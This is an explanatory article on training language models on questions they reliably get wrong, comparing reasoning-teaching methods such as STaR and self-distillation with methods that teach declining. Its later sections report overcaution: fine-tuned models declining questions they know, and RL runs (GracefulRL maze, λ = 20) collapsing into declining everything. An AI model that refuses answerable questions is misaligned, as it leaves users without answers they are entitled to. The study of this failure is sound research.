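A model that has learned to say "I don't know" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK no longer misleads anyone, but it still can't count them. People who would rather teach the answer mainly object that declining leaves the model ignorant even though its trainers know the correct answer and could often explain it. They consider a failed question with a known answer the most informative training item there is.

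Information theory measures how informative an answer is by how improbable it was, so an answer with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. If the model already gives the correct answer 99% of the time, learning that it is correct provides about 0.01 bits. At 50% it provides 1 bit, and at 1% it provides 6.6. The correct answers to questions the model fails therefore carry the most information, yet reinforcement learning with a binary reward gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes these questions as potentially rich in learning signal and compares them to what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, the tasks that a learner can manage only with help.

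A model may reliably get many questions wrong. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, 32 attempts at each problem in a large set of mathematics training problems. It solved fewer than half of them even once. A trainer who dropped the problems it never solved would lose most of the set.

### How STaR writes reasons from the answer

The best-known method of this kind is STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and a set of questions with answers but no reasoning. They also wrote out rationales for a few questions (ten, for one of the tests) to show the model the format. Each round then goes as follows:

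1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, and writes a rationale and an answer.
2. If the answer matches the key, the trainers keep the rationale.
3. If it doesn't, they add the correct answer to the question as a hint and ask for a rationale again. They keep this one if it ends in the correct answer.
4. They delete the hint, so that the training example looks as if the model had reached the answer unaided.
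5. They fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything they kept, and use the new model to start the next round.

Steps 3 and 4 are rationalization. Without them, the model trains only on questions it already gets right, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems. The trainers restart from the original model each round to avoid overfitting, and stop when accuracy levels off.

One of the worked examples is the question of where you put your grapes just before checking out. The options are mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market. Suppose a model picks "fruit basket" because grapes are fruit. In step 3 it gets the question again, with the word "CORRECT" next to "grocery cart". It should now write a rationale like the one in the worked example: the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout, and a grocery cart fits that best. The stored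 training example contains the question without the "CORRECT" label, this rationale and the answer "grocery cart".

Fine-tuning on the bare answer would only make "grocery cart" more likely after a question about grapes. The rationale also connects the answer to "checking out", the clue that the first attempt missed. The same clue would help with other questions about shops, and the case for teaching the reasoning depends on that kind of transfer.

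### What the hint changes

Zelikman and colleagues treat the rationale *r* as a hidden step between the question *x* and the answer *y*. The chance that the model gives answer *y* is then a sum over all the rationales it might write:

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*r* | *x*) × p(*y* | *x*, *r*)

On a reliably wrong question, the rationales that lead to the right answer have almost no probability, so sampling from p(*r* | *x*) hardly ever produces one. With the answer in the prompt, the model samples from a different distribution, p(*r* | *x*, *y*), which Zelikman and colleagues suggest may be a better place to search. By Bayes' rule,

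p(*r* | *x*, *y*) = p(*r* | *x*) × p(*y* | *x*, *r*) / p(*y* | *x*).

Here is how that could work for the grapes, with invented numbers:

| Rationale | Probability without the answer | Chance it ends in "grocery cart" | Probability with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grapes are fruit, and fruit goes in a basket | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Shoppers put groceries in a cart before they pay | 1% | 100% | 69% |
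| Vague remarks about shopping | 9% | 5% | 31% |

With the hint, a trainer would need one or two samples on average to get the good rationale once, instead of about 100. The hint also makes the vague remarks more common, and a filter that checks only the final answer lets them through, so a kept rationale can still be poor.

This kind of training also pushes hardest on the questions the model fails. Fine-tuning on rationales drawn in exactly these proportions raises log p(*y* | *x*), the logarithm of the chance of a right answer. The gradient of this logarithm is the gradient of p(*y* | *x*) divided by p(*y* | *x*). Here p(*y* | *x*) is 1.45%, so the push is about 70 times as strong as it would be if training maximised the chance of a right answer directly, not its logarithm. A real model with the answer in its prompt only approximates these proportions. Zelikman and colleagues describe this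 hinted model as a "proposal distribution", which is easier to sample from than the distribution one actually wants, and leave the exact connection to later work.

### What STaR achieved in 2022

On CommonsenseQA, the test of everyday knowledge that includes the grapes question, GPT-J got 36.6% right with worked examples alone and 60.0% after fine-tuning on bare answers. Trained with STaR, it got 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times as large. Rationalization added 3.7 points, or about 45 of the 1,221 test questions.

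Most of the benefit of adding rationales therefore came from the questions the model could already solve. But the hints also seem to have helped on questions where they weren't used. Without rationalization, the training set covered 69.7% of the questions. With it, the final set covered 78.2% that the model had solved unaided, plus 8.5% that it had solved with a hint. Some of the increase in questions solved unaided may come from memory, since the model could solve a question with a hint in one round and without one in the next, but memory of the training questions can't explain the gain on the test.

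On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rationalization raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, or about eight test questions, and the run with rationalization also had ten more rounds. Hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions, so the model had little to learn from. GPT-J had solved only 3.1% of the problems when given worked examples, and it was probably too weak to write a chain of several calculations that ended in the right number, even when it was given that number. The GSM8K result is therefore better evidence of how hard the rationales were to produce than of what training on them does.

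Addition improved the most. The model had to write out each sum digit by digit, with the carries. Its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with rationalization. Rationalization also let the model learn sums of several lengths at once, whereas without it the model generally had to master one length before it made progress on the next. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% on sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without the working.

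As an alternative to hints, Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more attempts, with more randomness, until one was right. This produced worse models than using neither hints nor extra attempts, because many of the extra correct answers came with incorrect reasoning. Sampling ten attempts also takes about ten times as long as sampling one.

### The same model as teacher and student

STaR discards the model's failed attempts, but a family of methods from 2025 and 2026, called self-distillation, trains on them. The same model acts as both student and teacher. The student gets only the question and writes an attempt. The teacher also gets extra information, such as a correct solution, and processes the student's attempt one fragment at a time without writing anything itself. At each position, the extra information gives the teacher different probabilities for the next fragment, and training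 moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO and define the loss as

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π(· | *x*, *y* up to *t*) ‖ π(· | *x*, *f*, *y* up to *t*) ).

Here *x* is the question, *f* is the extra information, and "*y* up to *t*" is what the student has written before position *t*. The first π gives the student's probabilities for the next fragment, and the second gives the teacher's, which training treats as a fixed target. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more.

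Suppose the student has reached the point in the DEEPSEEK question where it states the count:

| Next fragment | Student | Teacher, with the solution | log(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 50% | 10% | −1.61 |
| "3" | 49% | 5% | −2.28 |
| "1" | 1% | 85% | +4.44 |

The divergence at this position is 1.88. The last column is each fragment's advantage, so the correct count has a positive advantage even if the student wrote "2" in every attempt. In that case, every advantage in GRPO would be zero.

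The order of the two distributions matters for questions like this. The formula above weights each fragment by the student's probability, and the student gives the correct count, "1", a probability of only 1%. If the teacher's distribution comes first, the formula weights each fragment by the teacher's probability instead. In the simplest case, with one adjustable number per fragment, this makes the first push towards "1" about 13 times as strong.

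*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) puts the teacher first in the divergence. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, this order raised the small model Qwen3-1.7B's score from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 training steps, while the other order reached 37.5%. Hübotter and colleagues ended up using a symmetric variant of the divergence, which made training more stable.

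The two methods also differ in where the solution comes from. SDPO uses one of the model's own successful attempts at the same question, along with any error messages from running its code. If every attempt fails, only the error messages are left. Zhao and colleagues give the teacher the reference solution from the training data, so their method also works on questions the model has never solved. In their example, the student must find the derivative of 3*x*² + 2*x* − 5 at *x* = 2. The teacher also sees the working (the derivative is 6*x* + 2, which gives 14) and is asked to write a fresh solution in its own way. Zhao and colleagues compare this to a student who gets a problem wrong, reads the worked solution and looks for where their reasoning failed.

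The idea depends on the teacher making good use of the solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested this by cutting off failed solutions just after an error and having the teacher continue from there. The teacher recovered 22.5 to 26 percentage points more often with the correct solution in its prompt than with the problem alone. It did worse with solutions to other problems than with no solution. The teacher clearly used the correct solution, though it may have re-solved the problem from it without finding the mistake.

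In the best reported results, SDPO and a method from Zhao and colleagues both outperformed GRPO. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Zhao and colleagues raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on three mathematics competitions from 37.1% to 43.4% at the best checkpoint, while GRPO reached 37.7%. Qwen3-8B gained less, rising from 61.8% to 64.8%, compared with 64.0% for GRPO. Their method needed one attempt of about 1,000 tokens per problem, while GRPO needed eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

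These gains may not reflect much learning from the solutions. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that SDPO's coding gains came from testing on the training problems and didn't carry over to new ones, and that the gains of Zhao and colleagues came mostly from the teacher's more deliberate thinking mode. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found large losses in mathematics and traced them to the teacher expressing less doubt when it has the solution.

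Hübotter and colleagues also tried SDPO on nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B solves in fewer than about one in 2,000 attempts. The model trained on each problem separately, using only the error messages from its failed programs. It found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for plain repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation that included the same messages. The sample is small and includes only problems that at least one of the three methods solved. Still, the result shows that a model can learn something from failures before its first success if the feedback explains what went wrong.

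### Hints that trainers later withdraw

Another group of methods keeps the binary reward but temporarily makes the question easier. If the model fails every attempt, the trainers add part of a solution to the prompt. Some attempts then succeed and others fail, so the advantages are no longer all zero. At test time, the model gets the question without the partial solution.

Qu and colleagues built a set of mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times out of 128. For each one, they looked for the shortest opening section of a written solution that let the model succeed at least once. They then ran reinforcement learning on an equal mix of the original problems and the versions with hints. The model never trains on the text of the hint itself, only on what it writes after it. The table shows accuracy on these same problems after training, without hints:

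| Training on the hard problems | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, no hints | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the full written solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning did surprisingly well on problems the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Some of these were never impossible, because 128 failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%, and over a long run the model will find a few solutions by chance. The hints made more difference in a realistic mixture of problems. When Qu and colleagues added 1,000 easier problems, accuracy in one attempt on the hard set was 14.0% with hints but only 2.2% without them, because most of the training without hints went to problems the model could already partly solve.

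Fine-tuning on the full solutions did far worse than either kind of reinforcement learning and also lowered the model's scores on other tests. Qu and colleagues attribute this to people writing solutions in a very different style from the model's reasoning. Teaching the reasoning therefore seems to work better when the model writes most of it.

Accuracy also improved on new problems, though by less. In the run with 1,000 easier problems, hints raised accuracy from 37.0% to 40.5% on HMMT 2025, a hard mathematics competition, but only from 61.9% to 62.0% on AIME 2025.

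Qu and colleagues propose an explanation for why practice with hints helps a model on problems without them. With the hint, the model learns to finish a solution from partway through. Without it, the model only has to reach a similar point by itself, which is easier if its hinted attempts went back over the early steps. To test this, they told the model not to restate or rework any part of the hint. It then did better on the problems with hints and worse on those without, as the explanation predicts.

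How much help to give is a separate choice. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the length of the hint during training so that about half of all attempts succeed. A group of eight attempts with *k* correct contains *k*(8 − *k*) pairs of a right and a wrong attempt to learn from. That is none when *k* is 0, seven when it is 1 and 16, the most possible, when it is 4. The hints shrink to nothing over roughly the last fifth of training. With the same amount of computation, this method reached 2.1 times GRPO's accuracy on new problems of the same kind for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 1.6 times for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

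Chen, Peng and colleagues need only the correct answer to a problem to produce a hint for it. As in STaR, the model is given the answer and explains why it is right. It then condenses the explanation into a general hint about the knowledge the problem requires, without revealing the answer. The trainers add this hint only when all the model's attempts have failed. Across six tests, average accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.8 percentage points higher than with GRPO for the three models they tried, and up to 3.4 points higher when a stronger model wrote the hints. Hints helped less when they revealed more, and giving the answer itself made the results worse than with GRPO alone. This is a reason for caution about STaR's original method, although STaR used fine-tuning and a much weaker model.

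Other methods also try to stop the model from depending on the help. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints and favours the hints that successful answers depend on least. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reveals the reference solution bit by bit and accepts a hinted answer only if it scores higher than every unhinted one. It describes the hinted attempts as a proposal distribution, as Zelikman and colleagues did.

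### Which errors this can fix

Teaching the answer with its reasoning is the natural remedy when the model uses a faulty procedure or when a problem is slightly beyond its ability. The model that divided by 1,000 to convert GPa⁻¹ to TPa⁻¹ could learn that a terapascal is 1,000 gigapascals, so one per gigapascal is 1,000 per terapascal. The same reasoning works for any inverse unit.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) provides evidence that many failures are of this kind. It took 98 mathematics problems that a model had never solved and used verified solutions to identify the reasoning each one needed. It then added a simpler subproblem to the model's prompt that called for an ability used in the solution. With this help, the model solved 78 of the 98 at least once, with an average accuracy of 46.9%. The subproblems may have pointed towards the right method, since they were chosen using the solutions,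 but the model still had to solve the full problems.

This approach works only on questions that aren't too far beyond the model's ability. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't get started even on addition. Qu and colleagues expect that hints may not be enough when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, and that developers may then have to train it directly on the solution.

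Teaching the reasoning helps much less when the model is missing an isolated fact. No reasoning leads to a stranger's birthday, so a rationale for the date would add nothing, and repeated fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know can damage its other answers. Misconceptions fall somewhere in between. If the model already has the facts that contradict its mistake, a rationale can connect them to the right answer, but otherwise correcting the mistake is more like teaching the birthday.

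The policy does harm when the answer key is wrong, and the information measure increases the harm. In the school problem about 14 bags of cookies, a good model gives the key's wrong answer, "2", almost no probability, so the measure would rank this question among the most valuable in the set.

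## The case for teaching the model to decline

Someone who asks for Adam Kalai's birthday is better off with "I don't know" than with any of the three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave. People who favour declining extend this judgment to every question a model reliably gets wrong. They argue that a wrong answer is usually worse for the user than no answer, because the user either acts on it or has to take time to check it. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek-R1 trying to make 0.3 out of the numbers 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The model wrote an expression that equals 0.6 and stated that it equalled 0.3. A user with a calculator would catch this, but a similar error midway through a long proof is much harder to find.

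When a model fails a question sixteen times out of sixteen, trainers also know enough to make "I don't know" the target answer. This requires neither a correct rationale nor an ability the model lacks, so the policy suits missing facts as well as problems far out of reach. It also limits the damage from a faulty answer key. In the problem about 14 bags of cookies, the key would teach a good model to say it can't solve a problem it can actually solve, but it wouldn't train the model to argue for a false answer.

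### Asking the model first

Prompting alone rarely gets models to decline, which is a reason to train them to do so. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 leading models of the time on school maths, medical and graduate-level science questions. They told each model that a right answer would score +1, "I don't know" would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, and the size of the penalty made almost no difference. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, whereas one that declines every question scores zero.

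Prompted models can also decline the wrong questions. Guan and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They counted a puzzle as solvable for a model if the model solved it more than half the time. As the puzzles got harder, the share of unsolvable ones that a prompted Qwen3-32B declined fell from 100% to about 30%, while the share of solvable ones it declined rose from zero to about 10%.

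### Learning to decline from examples

Supervised fine-tuning needs a rule for choosing which questions get a refusal, and wording for the refusal. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ask the model each training question once. If its answer matches the answer key, the training example contains the question, the correct answer and the words "I am sure". If it doesn't match, the example ends with "I am unsure" instead. This still trains the model to give answers it didn't know, but also to say that it is unsure of them. In a variant, the expression of doubt replaces the answer.

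In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sample ten of the model's answers to each question. In their main setting, they treat a question as known only if all ten are right. They train the model to answer known questions with one of its own correct answers, and all other questions with a fixed sentence that begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge".

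Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a rule that targets questions the model reliably gets wrong. The developers had Llama 3 write factual questions about snippets of its own pretraining text, sampled answers to each question, and had Llama 3 grade them. When the answers were consistently informative and incorrect, Llama 3 wrote a refusal for the fine-tuning data. Requiring informative answers excludes questions that the model already avoids answering. The rule doesn't require the wrong answers to agree, so it applies whether the model repeats one wrong answer or gives several different ones.

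The strictest rule comes from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, who sample 256 answers and relabel a question "I don't know" only if every one is wrong. The rules part company on questions that the model sometimes gets right. If attempts are independent, the chance that a question ends up with a refusal or an "unsure" label is:

| True chance of success per attempt | Zhang and colleagues: one attempt, wrong | Cheng and colleagues: any of ten wrong | Wei and colleagues: all 256 wrong |
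|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% | over 99.9% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | under 0.1% |

Cheng and colleagues' main rule marks as unknown about two-thirds of the questions that a model gets right nine times in ten. Unsurprisingly, their fine-tuned model became too cautious and declined questions it knew. They reduced the problem with preference training on pairs built from the same labels, which taught the model to prefer a correct answer to a refusal on known questions and a refusal to its own wrong answer on unknown ones. These pairs avoid the choice between two wrong answers that makes ordinary preference training risky on unknown questions, but building them requires an answer key. After training, Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model, correctly answered or rightly declined up to 79% of test questions, though "rightly" here includes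 declining a question it would usually get right.

Zhang and colleagues also tried labelling by disagreement instead of by errors. They sample ten answers and compute the entropy,

*u* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of the ten that give a particular answer. Half of the questions, those with the highest entropy, get "I am unsure" and the rest get "I am sure". Ten different birthdays have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, and five 2s and five 3s on the DEEPSEEK question have ln 2, or 0.69. A same-answer error has an entropy of zero. The rule would label it "sure", which is the opposite of what the trainer wants, so the method is a poor choice for the errors that most need a warning.

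Zhang and colleagues tested how well the examples work by measuring average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On exam questions from the subjects used in training, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9% with their method and 51.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, but LLaMA-7B scored only slightly higher with their method, at 59.1% compared with 58.2%.

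Wei and colleagues tested refusal labels on CRAG, a set of factual questions, using the 256-sample rule. Training Llama-3.1-8B with these labels lowered its share of wrong answers from 44.5% to 39.5%, but also lowered its share of right answers from 40.1% to 25.8%. Most of the loss in right answers came from fine-tuning on short factual answers, which fits what Gekhman and colleagues found. Fine-tuning on the correct answers alone cut right answers to 28.9% and raised wrong ones to 71.1%. Compared with that, the refusal labels reduced wrong answers by 31.6 points and right answers by 3.1 points.

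### A reward between right and wrong

Reinforcement learning can teach declining without a list of questions to decline. The trainers replace the binary reward with a ternary one, such as +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Here are the GRPO advantages for groups of eight attempts under that reward:

| Correct | Declined | Wrong | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of declining | Advantage of a wrong answer |
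|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | – | – | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 7 | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | +0.94 | −0.13 | −1.21 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | +0.38 | −2.65 | – |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

In a group with seven errors, a single "I don't know" gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lucky correct answer gets under a binary reward. Training encourages declining when errors outnumber right answers and discourages it otherwise, so the 50% break-even rule applies within each group. The same reply can therefore be encouraged on one question and discouraged on another, without anyone sorting the questions in advance.

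A group of eight wrong answers still produces no training signal. If the model declines 1% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight contain a refusal, and if it never declines, none do. Mohamadi and colleagues deal with this by telling the model in every training prompt to say "I don't know" when it isn't confident enough.

In GRPO, the size of the penalty for errors matters only when a group contains a correct answer as well as errors and refusals. With seven errors and one refusal, dividing by the standard deviation cancels it out, so the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 100. With one correct answer, one refusal and six errors, a penalty of 10 gives the correct answer +1.84 and the refusal +1.62, so training encourages declining almost as strongly as solving the problem.

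Wei and colleagues applied the +1, 0, −1 reward to Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG. In the version of the test that supplies retrieved documents, the results were:

| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 0% | 49.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, ternary reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

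The ternary reward halved the share of wrong answers compared with the binary reward, but it also lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points. The trained model still gave more right answers than the untrained one, probably because it learned to use the documents better. Without documents, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, while right answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%.

The closest test of questions a model reliably gets wrong is a subset of CRAG that almost none of the methods could answer. The model trained with the ternary reward declined 84.5% of these questions and got the other 15.5% wrong. Models trained on correct answers or with the binary reward got nearly all of them wrong.

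Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for declining. If that reward is *r* and the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* − (1 − *p*) > *r*, or *p* > (1 + *r*)/2.

| Reward for declining | Break-even chance | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
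| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The first increase in caution adds 8.6 points of refusals, which replace 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of right ones. The next adds 9.7 points, but 6.1 of those replace right answers. The model would have got roughly 63% of these extra declined questions right, which falls between the two break-even points of 50% and 75%. These are separate training runs, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the model responds to the reward much as expected from the arithmetic.

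One experiment by Wei and colleagues complicates the argument that known failures show exactly where to decline. They took the questions that the model had missed 256 times out of 256 and gave +1 for declining those and −1 for anything else. When the remaining questions had a binary reward, this cut wrong answers from 39.5% to 30.6%. When it was added to the ternary reward, wrong answers rose from 19.4% to 21.9%. They attribute the increase to the fixed list. The model changes during training, so it may become able to answer a question it always missed at the start, but it would still be penalized for trying. The ternary reward, by contrast, in effect remeasures the pass rate with every group.

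Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, with a penalty λ for wrong answers:

| Penalty λ | What the trained model did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost never declined, about 15% wrong |
| 1 | 77.5% right, 19.5% declined, about 3% wrong |
| 10 | About 40% declined, under 1% wrong |
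| 20 | Declined everything |

The paper also gives the error rate for λ = 1 as below 2%, which doesn't fit its other figures. Models trained with penalties of 1 to 5 declined 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, so their caution was largely appropriate. The length limit may have caused some of it. Answers longer than 4,096 tokens incurred 1.5 times the penalty, and about 40% of answers were that long before training. The models may have learned to decline long puzzles because they would reach the limit, even if they could have solved them with more tokens.

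### Rewriting failures as refusals

Guan and colleagues get a signal from groups in which the model neither succeeds nor declines. Their method, CaRL, mirrors the rationalization step in STaR. Rationalization keeps the right answer and has the model write new reasoning that leads to it. CaRL keeps the reasoning from a failed attempt and has the model write a new ending:

1. The model makes several attempts at a question, which score +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.
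2. For each wrong attempt, the system copies the reasoning up to the final answer and drops the answer.
3. It adds an opening such as "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem. Here is how far I got:" and prompts the model for a short summary of what it tried.
4. This rewritten attempt scores 0 and joins the training batch alongside the original.

When all eight attempts are wrong, the group also includes eight refusals rewritten from them. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each refusal gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. GRPO alone would give every attempt an advantage of zero. The rewritten refusals don't encourage declining on easy questions. If seven of eight attempts are right, only the wrong one is rewritten as a refusal, and the advantages are +0.5 for each right answer, −1.0 for the refusal and −2.5 for the wrong answer.

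Each wrong attempt and its rewritten copy share the same reasoning. In the group of eight failures, that reasoning gets −1 in the wrong attempt and +1 in the copy, so the two pushes largely cancel. The remaining push applies where the reasoning stops, towards declining and away from the wrong answer. This precisely targets the false conclusion but does little to discourage the specious reasoning before it.

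The table gives results on Countdown puzzles with four, six or eight numbers. The last column shows the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

| Model and training | Right | Declined | Failures answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 59.7% | 13.9% | 65.5% |
| Binary reward | 64.1% | 0.3% | 99.0% |
| Ternary reward, no rewriting | 62.7% | 0.5% | 99.0% |
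| Fine-tuning on correct answers and refusals | 59.1% | 35.2% | 17.0% |
| CaRL | 61.0% | 37.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, none | 63.3% | 7.9% | 78.6% |
| Binary reward | 56.4% | 2.2% | 95.0% |
| Ternary reward, no rewriting | 68.2% | 24.6% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers and refusals | 63.1% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| CaRL | 67.3% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning almost eliminated refusals in both models. After training with CaRL, the smaller model answered only about 2% of all puzzles incorrectly, down from 26%, and answered slightly more correctly than before training.

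The rows without rewriting are harder to explain. The ternary reward on its own did nothing for the 8B model, even when Guan and colleagues raised the reward for declining to 0.5, but it worked fairly well for the 14B model. They argue that untrained models never decline, so the reward has no refusals to reinforce. Their figures don't fit this well, because the 8B model declined 13.9% of the time before training and the 14B model only 7.9%. Perhaps the smaller model tended to decline puzzles it more often got right than wrong. Training penalises a refusal in any group where right answers outnumber wrong ones, and with nearly 60% of attempts succeeding, there must have been many such groups.

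Plain fine-tuning also came close to CaRL on these puzzles, though the two differ much more on new tasks. On the hardest puzzles, the CaRL model declined more often than the fine-tuned 8B model and did so sooner, writing 6,156 tokens on average compared with 9,133.

### Models that decline everything

Too much pressure to decline produces a model that never makes a mistake but is useless. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this happens. It assigns a reward of 1 for success, *c* for a safe fallback such as declining, and 0 for an error, with *c* between 0 and 1. A model with accurate estimates of its chance of success would make an attempt whenever that chance was above *c*. Rewards of +1 for success, 0 for declining and −1 for an error are equivalent to *c* = 0.5.

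Their simplest test is a maze with a goal that takes some searching to find and a safe square that is easy to reach. With *c* at 0.4, two standard training methods, GRPO and its close relative RLOO, produced a player that, within a few updates, went to the safe square every time and never recovered. Other values of *c* didn't help much. With RLOO, the player abandoned the safe square at 0.1, made some progress and then stalled at 0.2, and collapsed at every value tested from 0.3 up.

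The trouble starts because declining is easier to learn than solving. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts and declining pays 0.4. Declining then beats the average attempt, so training makes it more likely across the board, before the model has learned to tell the tasks it can do from those it can't. Once the model nearly always declines, training can hardly move it. Ordinary policy-gradient training, the family to which GRPO belongs, maximises the average reward

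*p*(success) + *c* × *p*(fallback).

Suppose a model has one adjustable number per outcome, and it declines 98% of the time, succeeds 1% and errs 1%. With *c* = 0.4, its average reward is 0.01 + 0.392 = 0.402. The push on the number for success is the probability of success times the margin of its reward over that average, or 0.01 × (1 − 0.402), which is about 0.006. The push weakens as the model declines more often. In a sample of eight attempts, it usually disappears, because all eight are usually refusals and each then has an advantage of zero.

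Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) × log *p*(success) + *c* × log(1 − *p*(error)).

At *c* = 0 only success counts, and at *c* = 1 only avoiding errors counts. In between, success satisfies both terms, declining satisfies only the second, and an error satisfies neither, so the order of preference is the same as before. The strength of the push changes, however, because the logarithm gives an outcome more weight the rarer it is. In the example above, the push towards success becomes 0.594, about 100 times as strong.

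That guarantee applies to the average update, not to each update computed from a finite sample. If every attempt at a question is an error, or every attempt is a refusal, GracefulRL gives no update either. It also collapsed in the maze at *c* = 0.8 when Arora and colleagues used 16 or 32 attempts per update, but not with 64. For a question with a true pass rate of zero, the method can shift the model from errors to refusals, but only after the model has declined at least once.

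The run at λ = 20 by Mohamadi and colleagues supports this diagnosis. With a penalty of 20 for each error, the model should answer only when it is more than 95% sure, but declining everything is still not the best policy. Declining everything scores zero, while their λ = 10 model scores 0.559 points per puzzle under the same penalty. A model of the same size could therefore learn a much better policy, but training at λ = 20 didn't produce one.

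For mathematics, Arora and colleagues trained one model at five values of *c* at once, with a different instruction for each. The instruction at *c* = 0 is to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, and at *c* = 0.8 it is to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". Users can then choose how cautious the model should be without retraining it. Cheng and colleagues had tried a similar idea with supervised fine-tuning, stating a confidence level in the prompt. On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the most cautious instruction cut the error rate of a model built on Qwen3-4B-Base from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 points.

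Those figures imply that the model solved at most 20.9% of the problems with the optimistic instruction and 17.8% with the cautious one, so with the cautious instruction it declined nearly three-quarters of them. When it answered, it was right at most two times in three, a large improvement on one in five with the optimistic instruction. But it still overrated its chances, because a model that attempted only problems it had more than an 80% chance of solving, as *c* = 0.8 requires, would be right more often.

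The alternatives did worse. With *c* at 0.4, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO learned to decline every training problem, while with GracefulRL it succeeded 21% of the time and declined 58% of the time. Arora and colleagues also tried tying the reward for declining to the model's current success rate, with the reward ranging from zero to 80% of that rate depending on the instruction. The 4B model's refusals rose to about 30%, then abruptly fell below 0.5% after about 850 steps. By the end, it got about 57% of its training attempts wrong.

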